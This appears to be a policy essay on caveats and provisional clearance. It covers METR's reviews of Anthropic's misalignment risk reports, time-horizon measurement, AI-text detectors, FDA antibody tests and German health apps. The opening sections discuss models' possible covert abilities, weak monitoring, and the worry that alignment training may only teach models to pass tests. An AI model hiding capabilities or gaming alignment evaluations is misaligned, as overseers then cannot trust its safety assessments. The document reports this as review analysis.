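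Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with older models because Mythos Preview was a bigger step up than previous releases. It had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it thought were tolerable for this model but not for more capable ones. It concluded that the risk was very low, but higher than before.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model known only as Model 2. Its argument about misalignment starts with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but the first limitation it lists is that those abilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. Anthropic raised its rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", as the security blog's commentary notes.

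The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but the models had saturated the best task-based tests, meaning that they did too well for the tests to be of much use. A saturated test can't support clearance because it can only show that the model has passed, so the developer has to rely on other evidence, such as what its own staff think of the model's work.

### What METR's reviewers made of the reports

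METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had already found problems with that kind of evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR criticised the small sample and the coarseness and framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

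On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of what people had learned since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the necessary research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated research in any of them. This reasoning is sensible for a model that has been out for three months, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a model, because most of the evidence doesn't exist before release.

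Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similarly mixed conclusion for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

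Their reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement itself. A model that is safe because its goals are good may stay safe if it becomes somewhat more capable and keeps the same goals, but one that is safe only because it can't do much damage becomes less safe as its capabilities improve, even if nothing else gets worse. A low rating based on limited capabilities therefore applies only to the models Anthropic had in July 2026.

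Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of its text. METR says that Anthropic did neither, and that Anthropic's comments led to minor clarifications but did not change the conclusions.

Anthropic's best answer is probably the one it had already given in the Opus 4.6 report, that several incomplete pieces of evidence can support a conclusion that none of them could support alone. METR's best guess about the risk was the same as Anthropic's. But a risk can be probably low even when we can't confidently rule it out, and if the possible outcome is a catastrophe, that uncertainty is a strong reason to keep every safeguard in place.

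METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the August report's section on automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to give a developer time to act before the danger arrives. It provides little warning if outside reviewers can't tell, months later, whether a model has crossed it.

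More outside reviewers wouldn't necessarily solve this. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims before anyone has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. For example, companies report good scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on those tests.

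### How METR's time horizon loses its caveats

METR's own best-known measurement shows how easily a caveat gets lost. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it can complete half the time, where the length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

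Here *t* is the time a person needs, *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

METR warns that its time-horizon figure applies mostly to software tasks that a program can mark, so it may not carry over to other kinds of work. METR also cautions that the figure doesn't measure how long a model can work unsupervised, and that the people it timed were slower than someone who knew the project, because they usually lacked an employee's background knowledge. The estimates can also be very imprecise. In February 2026, METR first put the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, and warned that the figure was extremely noisy because the model had nearly saturated METR's tasks.

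METR (2026) used this figure cautiously in its March review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. It listed the time horizon among its evidence but noted that it hadn't collected the data for that purpose and that the data only informed its impressions of what the model could do.

In January 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published an essay called *2026: This is AGI*, which extended METR's trend less carefully. It predicted that by 2028 AI agents would be able to work reliably on tasks that take human experts a full day, followed by tasks that take a year by 2034 and a century by 2037. But METR's figure describes tasks that a model fails half the time, so it doesn't support a prediction about reliable work. A model would finish a job made up of five such tasks about 3% of the time, if their results were independent. The prediction also covers the work of human experts in general,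 although METR's tasks were mostly about software.

The trend seems to be sound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. If the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. Sequoia may even have been too cautious about the dates, since METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 a month later was already longer than a working day. But that estimate was for a 50% success rate, and the essay's readers had no way of knowing that the dates were also based on a 50% success rate.

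Dropping the caveat can also make a model look safer than it is. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so it will sometimes succeed at longer tasks. A developer therefore can't conclude that a model with a two-day horizon is unable to carry out an attack that would take an expert a month. If the model has a 10% chance at some dangerous task and can make 20 independent attempts, it will succeed at least once about 88% of the time. An attacker who can tolerate failed attempts needs only one success, while an investor who wants to replace an employee needs a model that nearly always succeeds.

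Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are becoming harder to measure. Harder tasks would help, but METR would need to find people who can do them and time their work, which would take at least a month for a task that takes an expert that long.

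## OpenAI's detector of AI-written text

OpenAI released a free detector of AI-written text on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT, and warned people not to rely on it. A teacher who overlooks such a warning may accuse an honest student of cheating. OpenAI withdrew the detector less than six months later.

The detector was a language model that OpenAI had trained further on pairs of texts about the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI model. A user pasted in a passage and got one of five labels, from "very unlikely" to "likely" AI-generated. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a "challenge set" of English texts, the detector labelled 26% of the AI-written texts as likely AI-written and wrongly labelled 9% of the human-written ones as AI-written.

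OpenAI warned on the same page that nobody should use the detector as "a primary decision-making tool". It was very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters, worked much worse in languages other than English, and was sometimes confidently wrong about human writing. People could also evade it by editing the text. *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat* (O'Brien and Gecker, 2023) quotes Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's alignment team, as saying that the company didn't know what patterns the detector responded to.

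On 20 July, OpenAI added a note to the page. The detector was no longer available "due to its low rate of accuracy".

### What a flag was worth

How many flags were correct depends on how many essays AI had written. Turnitin, whose software universities use to check for plagiarism, launched its own AI detector in April 2023 and soon had figures. Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023) reports that 3.5% of 38 million submissions contained at least 80% AI-written text, and just under a tenth contained at least 20%. Putting OpenAI's published error rates into the base-rate formula gives these results for 1,000 essays:

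| AI-written essays | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct | Unflagged essays that are AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (3.5%) | 9 | 87 | 9% | 2.9% |
| 100 (10%) | 26 | 81 | 24% | 8.3% |

At either rate, most of the flagged students would be innocent. AI would have to write more than a quarter of all essays before half the flags were correct.

A teacher learned even less when the detector didn't flag an essay. If AI wrote 10% of all essays, it also wrote 8.3% of the unflagged ones. A technology specialist at a Maryland school district told O'Brien and Gecker that he expected districts like his to unblock ChatGPT eventually, especially once OpenAI's detection service was in place. Those districts would have been relying on a tool that missed three quarters of AI-written text to justify allowing ChatGPT.

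These figures are rough. The detector may have made fewer mistakes in schools, since a "challenge set" is presumably harder than ordinary homework. Turnitin's estimates of AI use also come from a detector that makes mistakes. But unless OpenAI's detector also caught more AI-written essays in schools, its false positive rate would have had to be below 2.9%, less than a third of the published figure, for most flags to be correct at 10% AI use.

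### Why OpenAI released a weak tool

OpenAI said at the launch that it wanted feedback on whether imperfect detectors were useful. It gave further reasons in a case study for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition (OpenAI, 2024). Educators and others had been asking how to detect AI-written text, and other detectors were already circulating without a clear account of their limits. OpenAI said it hoped to put those limits in context by releasing its own detector and being open about that detector's limits.

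This is a reasonable argument if teachers are going to use some detector anyway, since one with published error rates is better than one without. But OpenAI could have published a warning about detectors without releasing another one. Teachers also probably trusted a detector from the company that made ChatGPT more than its error rates justified.

The fullest published account of the feedback seems to be a short passage in the same case study. OpenAI took the detector down because of feedback about its accuracy and concern that people were relying on it for consequential decisions "despite the clearly stated limitations". It concluded that users may not consider a tool's limits and may gain false confidence. The passage doesn't give the number of users, an error rate on real essays or an example of a decision based on the detector.

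The release was a poor way to measure accuracy because a teacher who pastes in a suspicious essay usually doesn't know who wrote it. A developer can test a detector better, and without anyone accusing a student, by running it on papers written before ChatGPT's release, since nearly every flag would be a mistake. Turnitin did this with 800,000 papers and reported a false positive rate below 1% for documents its detector scored as more than 20% AI-written.

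### Turnitin's warning at two universities

Turnitin gives teachers much the same warning about its own detector that OpenAI gave. *Using the AI Writing Report* says that the detector "may not always be accurate" and that teachers shouldn't use it as the sole basis for action against a student. It says that deciding whether a student has broken the rules takes "further scrutiny and human judgment".

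Australian Catholic University repeated the warning to its staff and made it stricter. According to its *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, a flag could be a useful first sign, but staff had to include additional evidence in any case they referred for investigation.

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that the university's internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. Emails and other documents indicated that the university regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. The detector scored one paramedic student's essay as 84% AI-written. When he asked for the rest of the evidence, the university sent him a copy of the essay without the highlighting.

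The university called the figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and had immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. If the leaked total is right, a quarter would be about 1,500 cases. We don't know how many of those students were innocent, or how many innocent students were found guilty. The university wouldn't tell Bergin how many students it had wrongly accused.

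Even in defending itself, the university concedes that staff referred cases with no evidence except the flag, which its own rule prohibited. The university took six months to clear one nursing student, and meanwhile her transcript was marked "results withheld". She believes this is one reason she didn't get a graduate job. Staff also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended.

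The inquiries themselves harmed students, even though a flag that can only start an inquiry, like a police face match, is supposed to do little harm. Students had to prove their innocence, often after a long wait, and the university admitted that its investigations weren't always timely.

Australian Catholic University (2025) told staff in a notice that it would turn the detector off from 17 March as a pilot. Bergin reports that the university had known of problems with the detector for more than a year before dropping it.

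Washington State University had a similar problem. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026) reports that 33% of the university's hearing-board cases about AI between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted a detector's result without other evidence. The board followed the warning that the accusers had ignored, but only after the students had gone through a formal case. Davis also estimates that Turnitin wrongly flagged about 1,485 assessments in autumn 2024. This figure is 1% of the 148,547 assessments that the university ran through the detector, not a count of confirmed errors.

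Some students did receive penalties. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes a case from the student complaints body for England and Wales, in which a university gave an autistic student a mark of zero for using AI. The complaints body found that the university hadn't properly considered the student's evidence, including essay plans. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

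### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

The best commercial detectors are now much more accurate than OpenAI's was. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on 495 passages that people had written before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%). Each missed at most 1% of the passages that AI models wrote from a short prompt.

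If a detector raised no false alarms on 495 independent passages, its false positive rate would be below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. But the passages came from only 99 authors, and if a detector tends to treat all of one author's work alike, the upper limit is closer to 3%. The authors were also established writers, not students.

Applicants' essays provide good evidence too. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on essays from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged virtually none from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT's release, but in 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. They found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often, a common criticism of earlier detectors.

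Suppose a detector catches 99% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones. If AI wrote 10% of essays, about 96% of the detector's flags would be correct, compared with 24% for OpenAI's detector. AI use has also grown, which makes any flag more likely to be correct. Turnitin (2026) reports that about 15% of essays since October 2025 were more than 80% AI-written.

Detectors vary widely in how often they mistake human writing for AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. The Becker Friedman Institute's 2025 summary of the research, published under the same title, reports that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. A school that uses a free, open-source detector today could therefore get much worse results than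 OpenAI's withdrawn detector gave.

OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* still tells teachers that, in the company's experience, detectors don't work, and that its own detector labelled Shakespeare as AI-generated. This advice is out of date for the best commercial detectors and unedited text, but much sounder for text that someone has edited or disguised. When Epoch AI asked models to imitate a particular author, the three detectors it tested missed 10% to 18% of the resulting texts, and at least 24% in scientific writing.

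*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii et al., 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on the abstracts of published papers. Neither flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015. After an AI model improved the prose of these and more recent abstracts, the detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the results, depending on the detector and the period. When these versions were run through a "humaniser", a program that disguises AI text, the detectors missed more than 96% of them.

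A student who uses AI to polish their own essay may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write the whole essay and then disguises it. Karr and colleagues didn't test student essays, though, and they asked the model to rewrite the prose, which goes further than correcting grammar. Whether a flag on polished text is a mistake depends on the rules. The programme that Isley and colleagues studied banned generative AI altogether, so a flag would be right there. Where a course allows AI help with wording, a flag can be right about AI use without being evidence of cheating.

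### Accuracy and warnings are separate problems

OpenAI's detector is a clear case of poor accuracy. The company published the 26% and 9% figures on the first day, so it knew the tool was weak before the six months of public use. The case is much weaker evidence that people ignored the warning, because OpenAI says they did but gives no examples.

Two universities' records show staff making accusations based on a Turnitin flag alone, although the detector seems to make few mistakes on purely human writing. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* reports a 2026 study of 81 essays in which Turnitin flagged none of the human ones but misjudged essays that mixed human and AI writing. The study is too small to confirm a false-positive rate below 1%, but it suggests that Turnitin's detector is much better than OpenAI's.

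So improving a detector doesn't make people heed its warning, and may make them less likely to. A teacher who investigates flags that are wrong three times out of four will soon learn to distrust them. If 96% of flags are right, a teacher who never investigates will rarely find out about a mistake, and an innocent student who is flagged will be harder to believe. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, with 90% of the work written by people, a university that checked as many assessments as Washington State did in autumn 2024 would still get about 670 false flags in a single term.

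This evidence doesn't show how often teachers ignore the warning. A teacher who sees a flag, talks to the student and drops the matter leaves no record, while a mishandled case can end up before a hearing board or in the news. Washington State's 33% is the closest figure to a rate, but it covers only cases that reached a hearing.

### Limits built into the software

Turnitin now enforces part of its warning through the software. The company found in tests that false positives were more common among scores below 20%, so since July 2024 its reports have shown an asterisk in place of any score from 1% to 19%. This keeps teachers from misusing those scores, but the reports still show higher ones, such as 84%.

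OpenAI had released its weak text detector to everyone, but it restricted access to a later, far more accurate image detector because it worried about overconfidence. In May 2024 it invited applications to test the new detector, which identifies images from DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator, starting with research labs and journalism non-profits. OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) reports that the detector identified about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI.

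Two years later, OpenAI offered the public a different kind of tool, which looks for hidden watermarks and signed records that its products attach to images. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that if the tool finds neither, it gives no definite verdict, because people can sometimes remove them. Users can therefore confirm that an image came from OpenAI, but they can't use the tool to rule that out.

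OpenAI had also developed a watermark for text, but in August 2024 it had still not released it. Anyone could defeat the watermark by having another model reword the text, and OpenAI worried that it might stigmatise people who use AI to help write in a second language. In October 2026 the company said it was extending its work on marking content to cover text in the European Union, to comply with the EU's AI Act.

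## COVID-19 antibody tests sold before review

In March 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let companies sell COVID-19 antibody tests that it hadn't reviewed, as long as the results came with written warnings. Any number of companies could do this, whereas OpenAI released one weak detector and could take it down whenever it chose. The FDA tightened the rules seven weeks later, and two of its senior officials have since called the policy flawed.

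### What an antibody test detects

Antibodies are proteins that the immune system makes to fight a particular infection, and an antibody test looks for them in a person's blood. COVID-19 antibody tests usually measure two kinds, one that forms 5 to 10 days after infection and another that forms after 7 to 10 days or more (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021, *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19*). Someone infected yesterday will therefore usually test negative, while someone who recovered weeks ago may test positive. Finding out whether a person has the virus now requires a test for the virus itself, such as a molecular test, which detects its genetic material.

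A positive result didn't prove that a person was immune, either. In spring 2020, nobody knew whether antibodies would prevent a second infection, what level a person would need or how long any protection would last. The result could also be wrong, since some tests reacted to antibodies against the coronaviruses that cause common colds.

The tests were better suited to studying whole populations. About a fifth of infections caused no symptoms, and many people who fell ill couldn't get a molecular test, so health officials needed antibody surveys to estimate how far the virus had spread.

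### The policy of 16 March 2020

In a public health emergency, the FDA can authorise a medical product on weaker evidence than usual, if it is reasonable to believe that the product may work and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The March policy removed even this requirement for antibody tests. Under the FDA's *Policy for Diagnostic Tests for Coronavirus Disease-2019 during the Public Health Emergency* (2020), a maker could sell a test once it had validated the test itself and notified the agency. It never had to apply for authorisation. The test reports had to include warnings along these lines:

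- The FDA has not reviewed this test.
- A negative result does not rule out infection, and doctors should consider a molecular test as well.
- Nobody should use the result as the sole basis for deciding whether a person has the virus.
- A positive result may come from an infection with a different coronavirus.

These four caveats about what the tests can do are sensible, but none covers immunity. A patient could accept them all and still conclude from a positive result that it was safe to visit elderly relatives.

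The FDA adopted the policy mainly because doctors weren't supposed to use these tests for diagnosis, so mistakes would do less harm. It also wanted to learn early how common the infection was and whether antibodies gave immunity. The agency was also short of staff. The responsible division usually handled about 100 test applications a year but was soon getting more than 100 a month, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the watchdog for the FDA's parent department. The agency chose to spend its reviewers' time on tests for active infection.

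The FDA also assumed that only expert laboratories would use the tests. *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, written in May 2020 by senior FDA officials Shah and Shuren, says the agency had meant to limit testing to laboratories federally certified for complex work. These laboratories could check a test's accuracy themselves and reject a bad one, and several did.

Federal laboratory rules limited unauthorised tests to high-complexity laboratories, but the March policy didn't state this explicitly. It allowed testing "in laboratories or by healthcare workers at the point-of-care", which could easily describe a nurse with a finger-prick kit. Hillebrenner and Stenzel (2020) listed the permitted places for these tests as "Clinical labs or point of care" in webinar slides from 25 March, which were published under the policy's title. On the same slide, they listed "High complexity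 labs only" for tests that laboratories developed themselves. The FDA stated the limit explicitly in May, when well over 100 tests were already on sale.

### How the limits broke down

Twelve developers had notified the FDA by 24 March. BioSpace's *Concerns Over Open-Door Policy for COVID-19 Tests Cited in New FDA Letter* reports that 37 commercial manufacturers had done so by the end of March and 164 by the end of April.

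Some of the companies selling antibody tests were established test makers, while others had previously sold scar lotion or "male enhancement powder". One company, Bodysphere, falsely announced that the FDA had authorised its test, and news outlets reported a breakthrough before the agency denied the claim. Other companies advertised their tests for diagnosis or home use. Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on antibody tests, mistakenly believing they would help find active infections. West and colleagues report that the manufacturer claimed a specificity of 97%, which means a false positive rate of 3%, but that the real specificity was close to 20%.

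The FDA's website listed every test the agency was notified of. West and colleagues argue that this confused buyers and made unvalidated tests look legitimate, even though the agency had done little more than acknowledge an email.

Meanwhile, politicians promoted the tests as proof of immunity, a use the warnings had not mentioned. On 31 March, 113 members of Congress from both parties urged the government to deploy antibody tests rapidly, to give people stuck at home a "simple, inexpensive means of proving their immunity". Speakers at the White House's coronavirus briefings mentioned antibody testing 45 times. Several governments considered "immunity passports", which would exempt people with antibodies from restrictions, until the World Health Organization warned against them in late April.

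*CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps* (Oakes, 2021) adds that the Trump administration required insurers to provide antibody tests free of charge. Insurers paid for uses that had no scientific support and that the FDA's warnings excluded. People who hoped to return to work therefore had a strong reason to get tested and often no reason to decline. The warnings came with the result, after they had decided to take the test.

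We can't tell how much of this the March policy caused. Demand would have been high under any rules, and some of the companies were breaking the existing rules. But the policy left the FDA with little control over which tests met that demand.

### What a positive result was worth

Suppose 5% of a town has had the virus, and a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so that it wrongly flags 5% of people without antibodies. Of 10,000 people, 500 have had the virus and 450 of them test positive. Another 9,500 haven't had it, and 475 of them test positive too. The positive predictive value is

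450 / (450 + 475) ≈ 49%

A person with a positive result is slightly more likely not to have had the virus than to have had it. As with misuse probes, the answer depends heavily on the base rate:

| Share who have had the virus | Correct positives per 10,000 | False positives per 10,000 | Positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

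False positives were dangerous because people wanted to treat a positive result as permission to stop taking precautions. This clearance use would have sent 475 people in the town back into crowded rooms without antibodies. Even the 450 correct positives wouldn't have justified dropping precautions, because nobody yet knew whether antibodies protected people.

Shah and Shuren suggested that some people might need a second test. If the two tests' errors were independent, about 94% of people who tested positive on both would have had the virus. That assumption is doubtful, though, because antibodies from an old cold could cause false positives on both tests.

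An antibody survey can tolerate far more errors, because researchers can subtract them from the total. If *r* is the share of people who test positive, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, the share who have had the virus is

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the town, 925 of 10,000 people test positive, so *r* is 9.25%. The formula gives (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5), which is exactly 5%. The researchers can calculate this without knowing which positive results are wrong.

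The researchers do need to know the test's error rates. If the true false positive rate were 8% and the manufacturer had claimed 5%, they would estimate that 8.4% of the town had had the virus, which is two thirds too many. So letting manufacturers validate their own tests made the tests less useful even for the purpose the FDA had in mind when it wanted them early.

### The correction in May

By late April, the FDA had warned doctors not to use antibody tests to diagnose patients and had started checking tests independently. On 4 May it changed the policy. *Policy for Coronavirus Disease-2019 Tests During the Public Health Emergency (Revised)* (2020) required commercial manufacturers to apply for authorisation within 10 business days of notifying the agency, or within 10 business days of 4 May if their tests were already on the market. They could keep selling in the meantime. Certified laboratories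 that developed their own antibody tests still didn't have to apply.

The FDA also set minimum standards for the first time, requiring a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of at least 95%. These are the figures in the example above, so in a town with 5% prevalence, about half the positive results from a test that only just passed would still be wrong. The agency's new application template did fill the gap in the March warnings, because it included suggested wording that nobody yet knew whether antibodies protect against reinfection.

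Manufacturers had to show this performance on at least 30 samples with antibodies and 75 without. A test that wrongly flagged 3 of the 75 would pass with an apparent false positive rate of 4%, but with so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 11%. If the true rate were 11%, only about 30% of positive results in the town would be correct. West and colleagues recommend at least 100 samples of each kind, and ideally several hundred when few people have had the disease.

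The most useful change was probably independent testing. The National Cancer Institute, a government research centre, assembled a panel of 30 samples with antibodies and 80 without, and ran manufacturers' tests on it. Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021) quotes officials as saying that the federal government had never before evaluated tests itself to inform FDA authorisations. Because the institute ran every test on the same samples, the FDA could compare tests directly without relying on what each company chose to report.

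By early 2021, the FDA had found inadequate performance data in the applications for two thirds of the antibody tests that the institute evaluated. It had also withdrawn authorisation from two tests, made by Chembio and Autobio, after they performed poorly in independent testing. Both had passed the FDA's review, so the manufacturer's own data clearly wasn't always enough to show that a test worked well.

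The FDA had removed 167 antibody tests from its list by November 2020 and 225 by 1 February 2021. It had also sent 15 warning letters and put 88 firms on an import alert, which lets officials stop their products at the border. Some tests were removed because their makers didn't apply in time, so the totals don't show how many tests were inaccurate. Removal only stopped further distribution. West and colleagues point out that the FDA never recalled the poor tests it had already allowed companies to sell, and only recommended that doctors stop using them.

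### How the FDA handled tests for active infection

The FDA had also allowed the sale of unreviewed tests for active infection, but from the start it required their makers to apply for authorisation within 15 business days. Few commercial manufacturers took up the offer. Only four had notified the FDA by 24 March, and most preferred to wait for authorisation before selling. One developer told the HHS Office of Inspector General that insurers wouldn't pay for its test until it was authorised. Authorisation also gave companies some protection from lawsuits.

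Laboratories were more eager, and many of their tests had faults. Of the first seven laboratories to notify the FDA, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three had problems with their test's design or validation. The agency later examined 125 applications for laboratory-developed tests and found such problems in 82 (66%).

That is about as bad as the result for antibody tests, although the two figures measure different things and neither comes from a random sample. A deadline for applying evidently didn't ensure that the tests were good when they went into use. It did require every maker to show the FDA its data, which gave reviewers a chance to find faults and order corrections. But this could take weeks or months, and patients were getting results in the meantime.

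The delays grew much longer. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that in September 2021 developers were free to offer 370 COVID-19 tests that were still awaiting review. FDA officials told the auditors that the risks of this arrangement had begun to outweigh the benefits as the number of unreviewed tests grew. The agency didn't start to phase it out until November 2021. By then it had authorised more than 400 tests, and the shortage was long over. The auditors recommended that the agency decide, before the next emergency, when to start and stop letting developers offer tests before review.

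### Whether the FDA should have waited

In May 2020, Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's medical device centre, defended the March policy, saying it had been appropriate when the agency adopted it. In February 2021, he and Timothy Stenzel, who was in charge of diagnostic tests, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the policy "was flawed". They wrote that they would not have allowed companies to sell antibody tests without review, even within the limits the agency had set. They accepted that other factors may have contributed to the flood of tests, but added that "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen".

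This is strong evidence because they were criticising their own decision. But they made that decision just after seeing how much harm a delay could do. On 4 February 2020, the FDA had authorised a molecular test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and for more than three weeks it was the only authorised test in the country. Many public health laboratories couldn't get it to work because of contamination during manufacturing, and by 21 February only seven were using it. Other laboratories could make their own tests, but many didn't know that they could apply for authorisation.

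FDA Law Blog's *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19*, written by lawyers who had represented test companies, links the early test shortage directly to the FDA. Rinehart's *Improving the FDA* cites an estimate that rapid home tests could have prevented 117,000 deaths between June and December 2020 and added $395 billion to US economic output.

These are good arguments for getting tests for active infection to people quickly, since someone who learns that they are infectious can stay at home. They apply poorly to antibody tests. In April 2020, people could do nothing useful with a positive antibody result, and the most tempting response to it was harmful. The wait for authorised tests would also have been fairly short. The FDA authorised its first antibody test on 1 April, 16 days after the policy began, and had authorised 12 by 4 May. Researchers could have started their surveys with those.

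Restricting unreviewed antibody tests to research would have saved the FDA as much review time as letting companies sell them did. Saving that time is the best defence of the policy, because reviewers were also needed for molecular tests, which mattered more, and one lead reviewer estimated that 80% of all submissions needed revisions. Under the policy, the FDA still spent a good deal of effort on warning letters, import alerts and removals.

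Independent testing would have eased the conflict between speed and accuracy. Britain paid for millions of antibody tests, but an evaluation at Oxford University found them unusable. Shuren and Stenzel want the US government to have a similar capacity ready before the next outbreak. A laboratory can prepare its staff and procedures in advance, but the samples have to come from people who have caught the new disease, so for the first few weeks there may be too few samples to validate any test properly.

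## Medical products approved on condition of later evidence

The antibody-test policy of March 2020 gave manufacturers no deadline for submitting evidence to the FDA. Other medical schemes also let patients use a product before anyone has shown that it works, but require the maker to supply the evidence later. Germany has done this with health apps since 2020, and the United States with drugs since 1992. The American scheme has run long enough to check how often makers supply the evidence.

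### How a health app gets onto Germany's list

German doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe apps that treat conditions such as depression, back pain and obesity, and patients can also ask their insurer for one directly. The official term for these apps is *digitale Gesundheitsanwendung*, or DiGA. Statutory health insurers have to pay for any app in a directory run by BfArM, the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices.

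BfArM has three months to assess a complete application. It checks the maker's statements about matters such as data protection and ease of use, and examines the evidence for a "positive healthcare effect", meaning that the app improves patients' health or their ability to deal with their illness. If the evidence is good enough, the app gets a permanent listing. If it isn't yet, the maker can apply for a provisional listing and a trial period of up to 12 months, according to Service Bremen, an official information site. Only apps in the lower risk classes are eligible for a provisional listing. Makers of riskier apps have to prove the effect before listing.

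During the trial, patients use the app as part of their treatment while the maker runs a study, usually one that compares people with and without the app. The maker can ask for another 12 months, but according to RegDesk, a consultancy, BfArM grants only one extension, and the maker has to explain why it couldn't finish in time and make a credible case that it will succeed with the extra year. If there is still no proof after 24 months, BfArM is supposed to remove the app.

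### Who pays during the trial

The insurers pay from the first day, at a price the maker chooses. A negotiated price applies from the 13th month, but the two sides can't negotiate it until the trial is over. Until then the insurers keep paying the maker's price, and the maker owes them the difference afterwards.

For the 40 apps that have completed this process, the average price of a typical 90-day course fell from €552 to €227, according to the national association of statutory insurers (GKV-Spitzenverband, 2026). A maker with average prices therefore owes €325 for each course sold after the first year if its app passes. If the app fails, the price for that period normally drops to zero and the maker owes the full €552. The maker keeps the first year's income in either case.

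This should discourage makers from dragging out a hopeless trial, because the debt grows with every sale. It works less well if the company goes bankrupt, and nine makers had declared insolvency by the end of 2025. One of them sold sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine that entered the directory in October 2022. After 24 months BfArM found no proof of a positive effect and removed it. A court then ordered BfArM in urgent proceedings to put it back, and the insurers had to keep paying €690 a course. The company's insolvency proceedings began in February 2025, and the insurers don't expect to recover their claims, which could exceed €10 million. BfArM removed the app again in January 2026, after a ruling by a higher court and more than three years of provisional use.

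### Results of the first 60 trials

By 31 December 2025, BfArM had listed 74 apps. Only 14 had proof of benefit when they were first listed, and the other 60 started with provisional listings. Of those 60, BfArM had made 34 permanent and removed 16, and 10 were still provisional. About one in five of the 34 permanent listings had a narrower scope than the provisional listing it replaced. By October 2026 the directory contained 62 apps, 50 of them permanent, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026).

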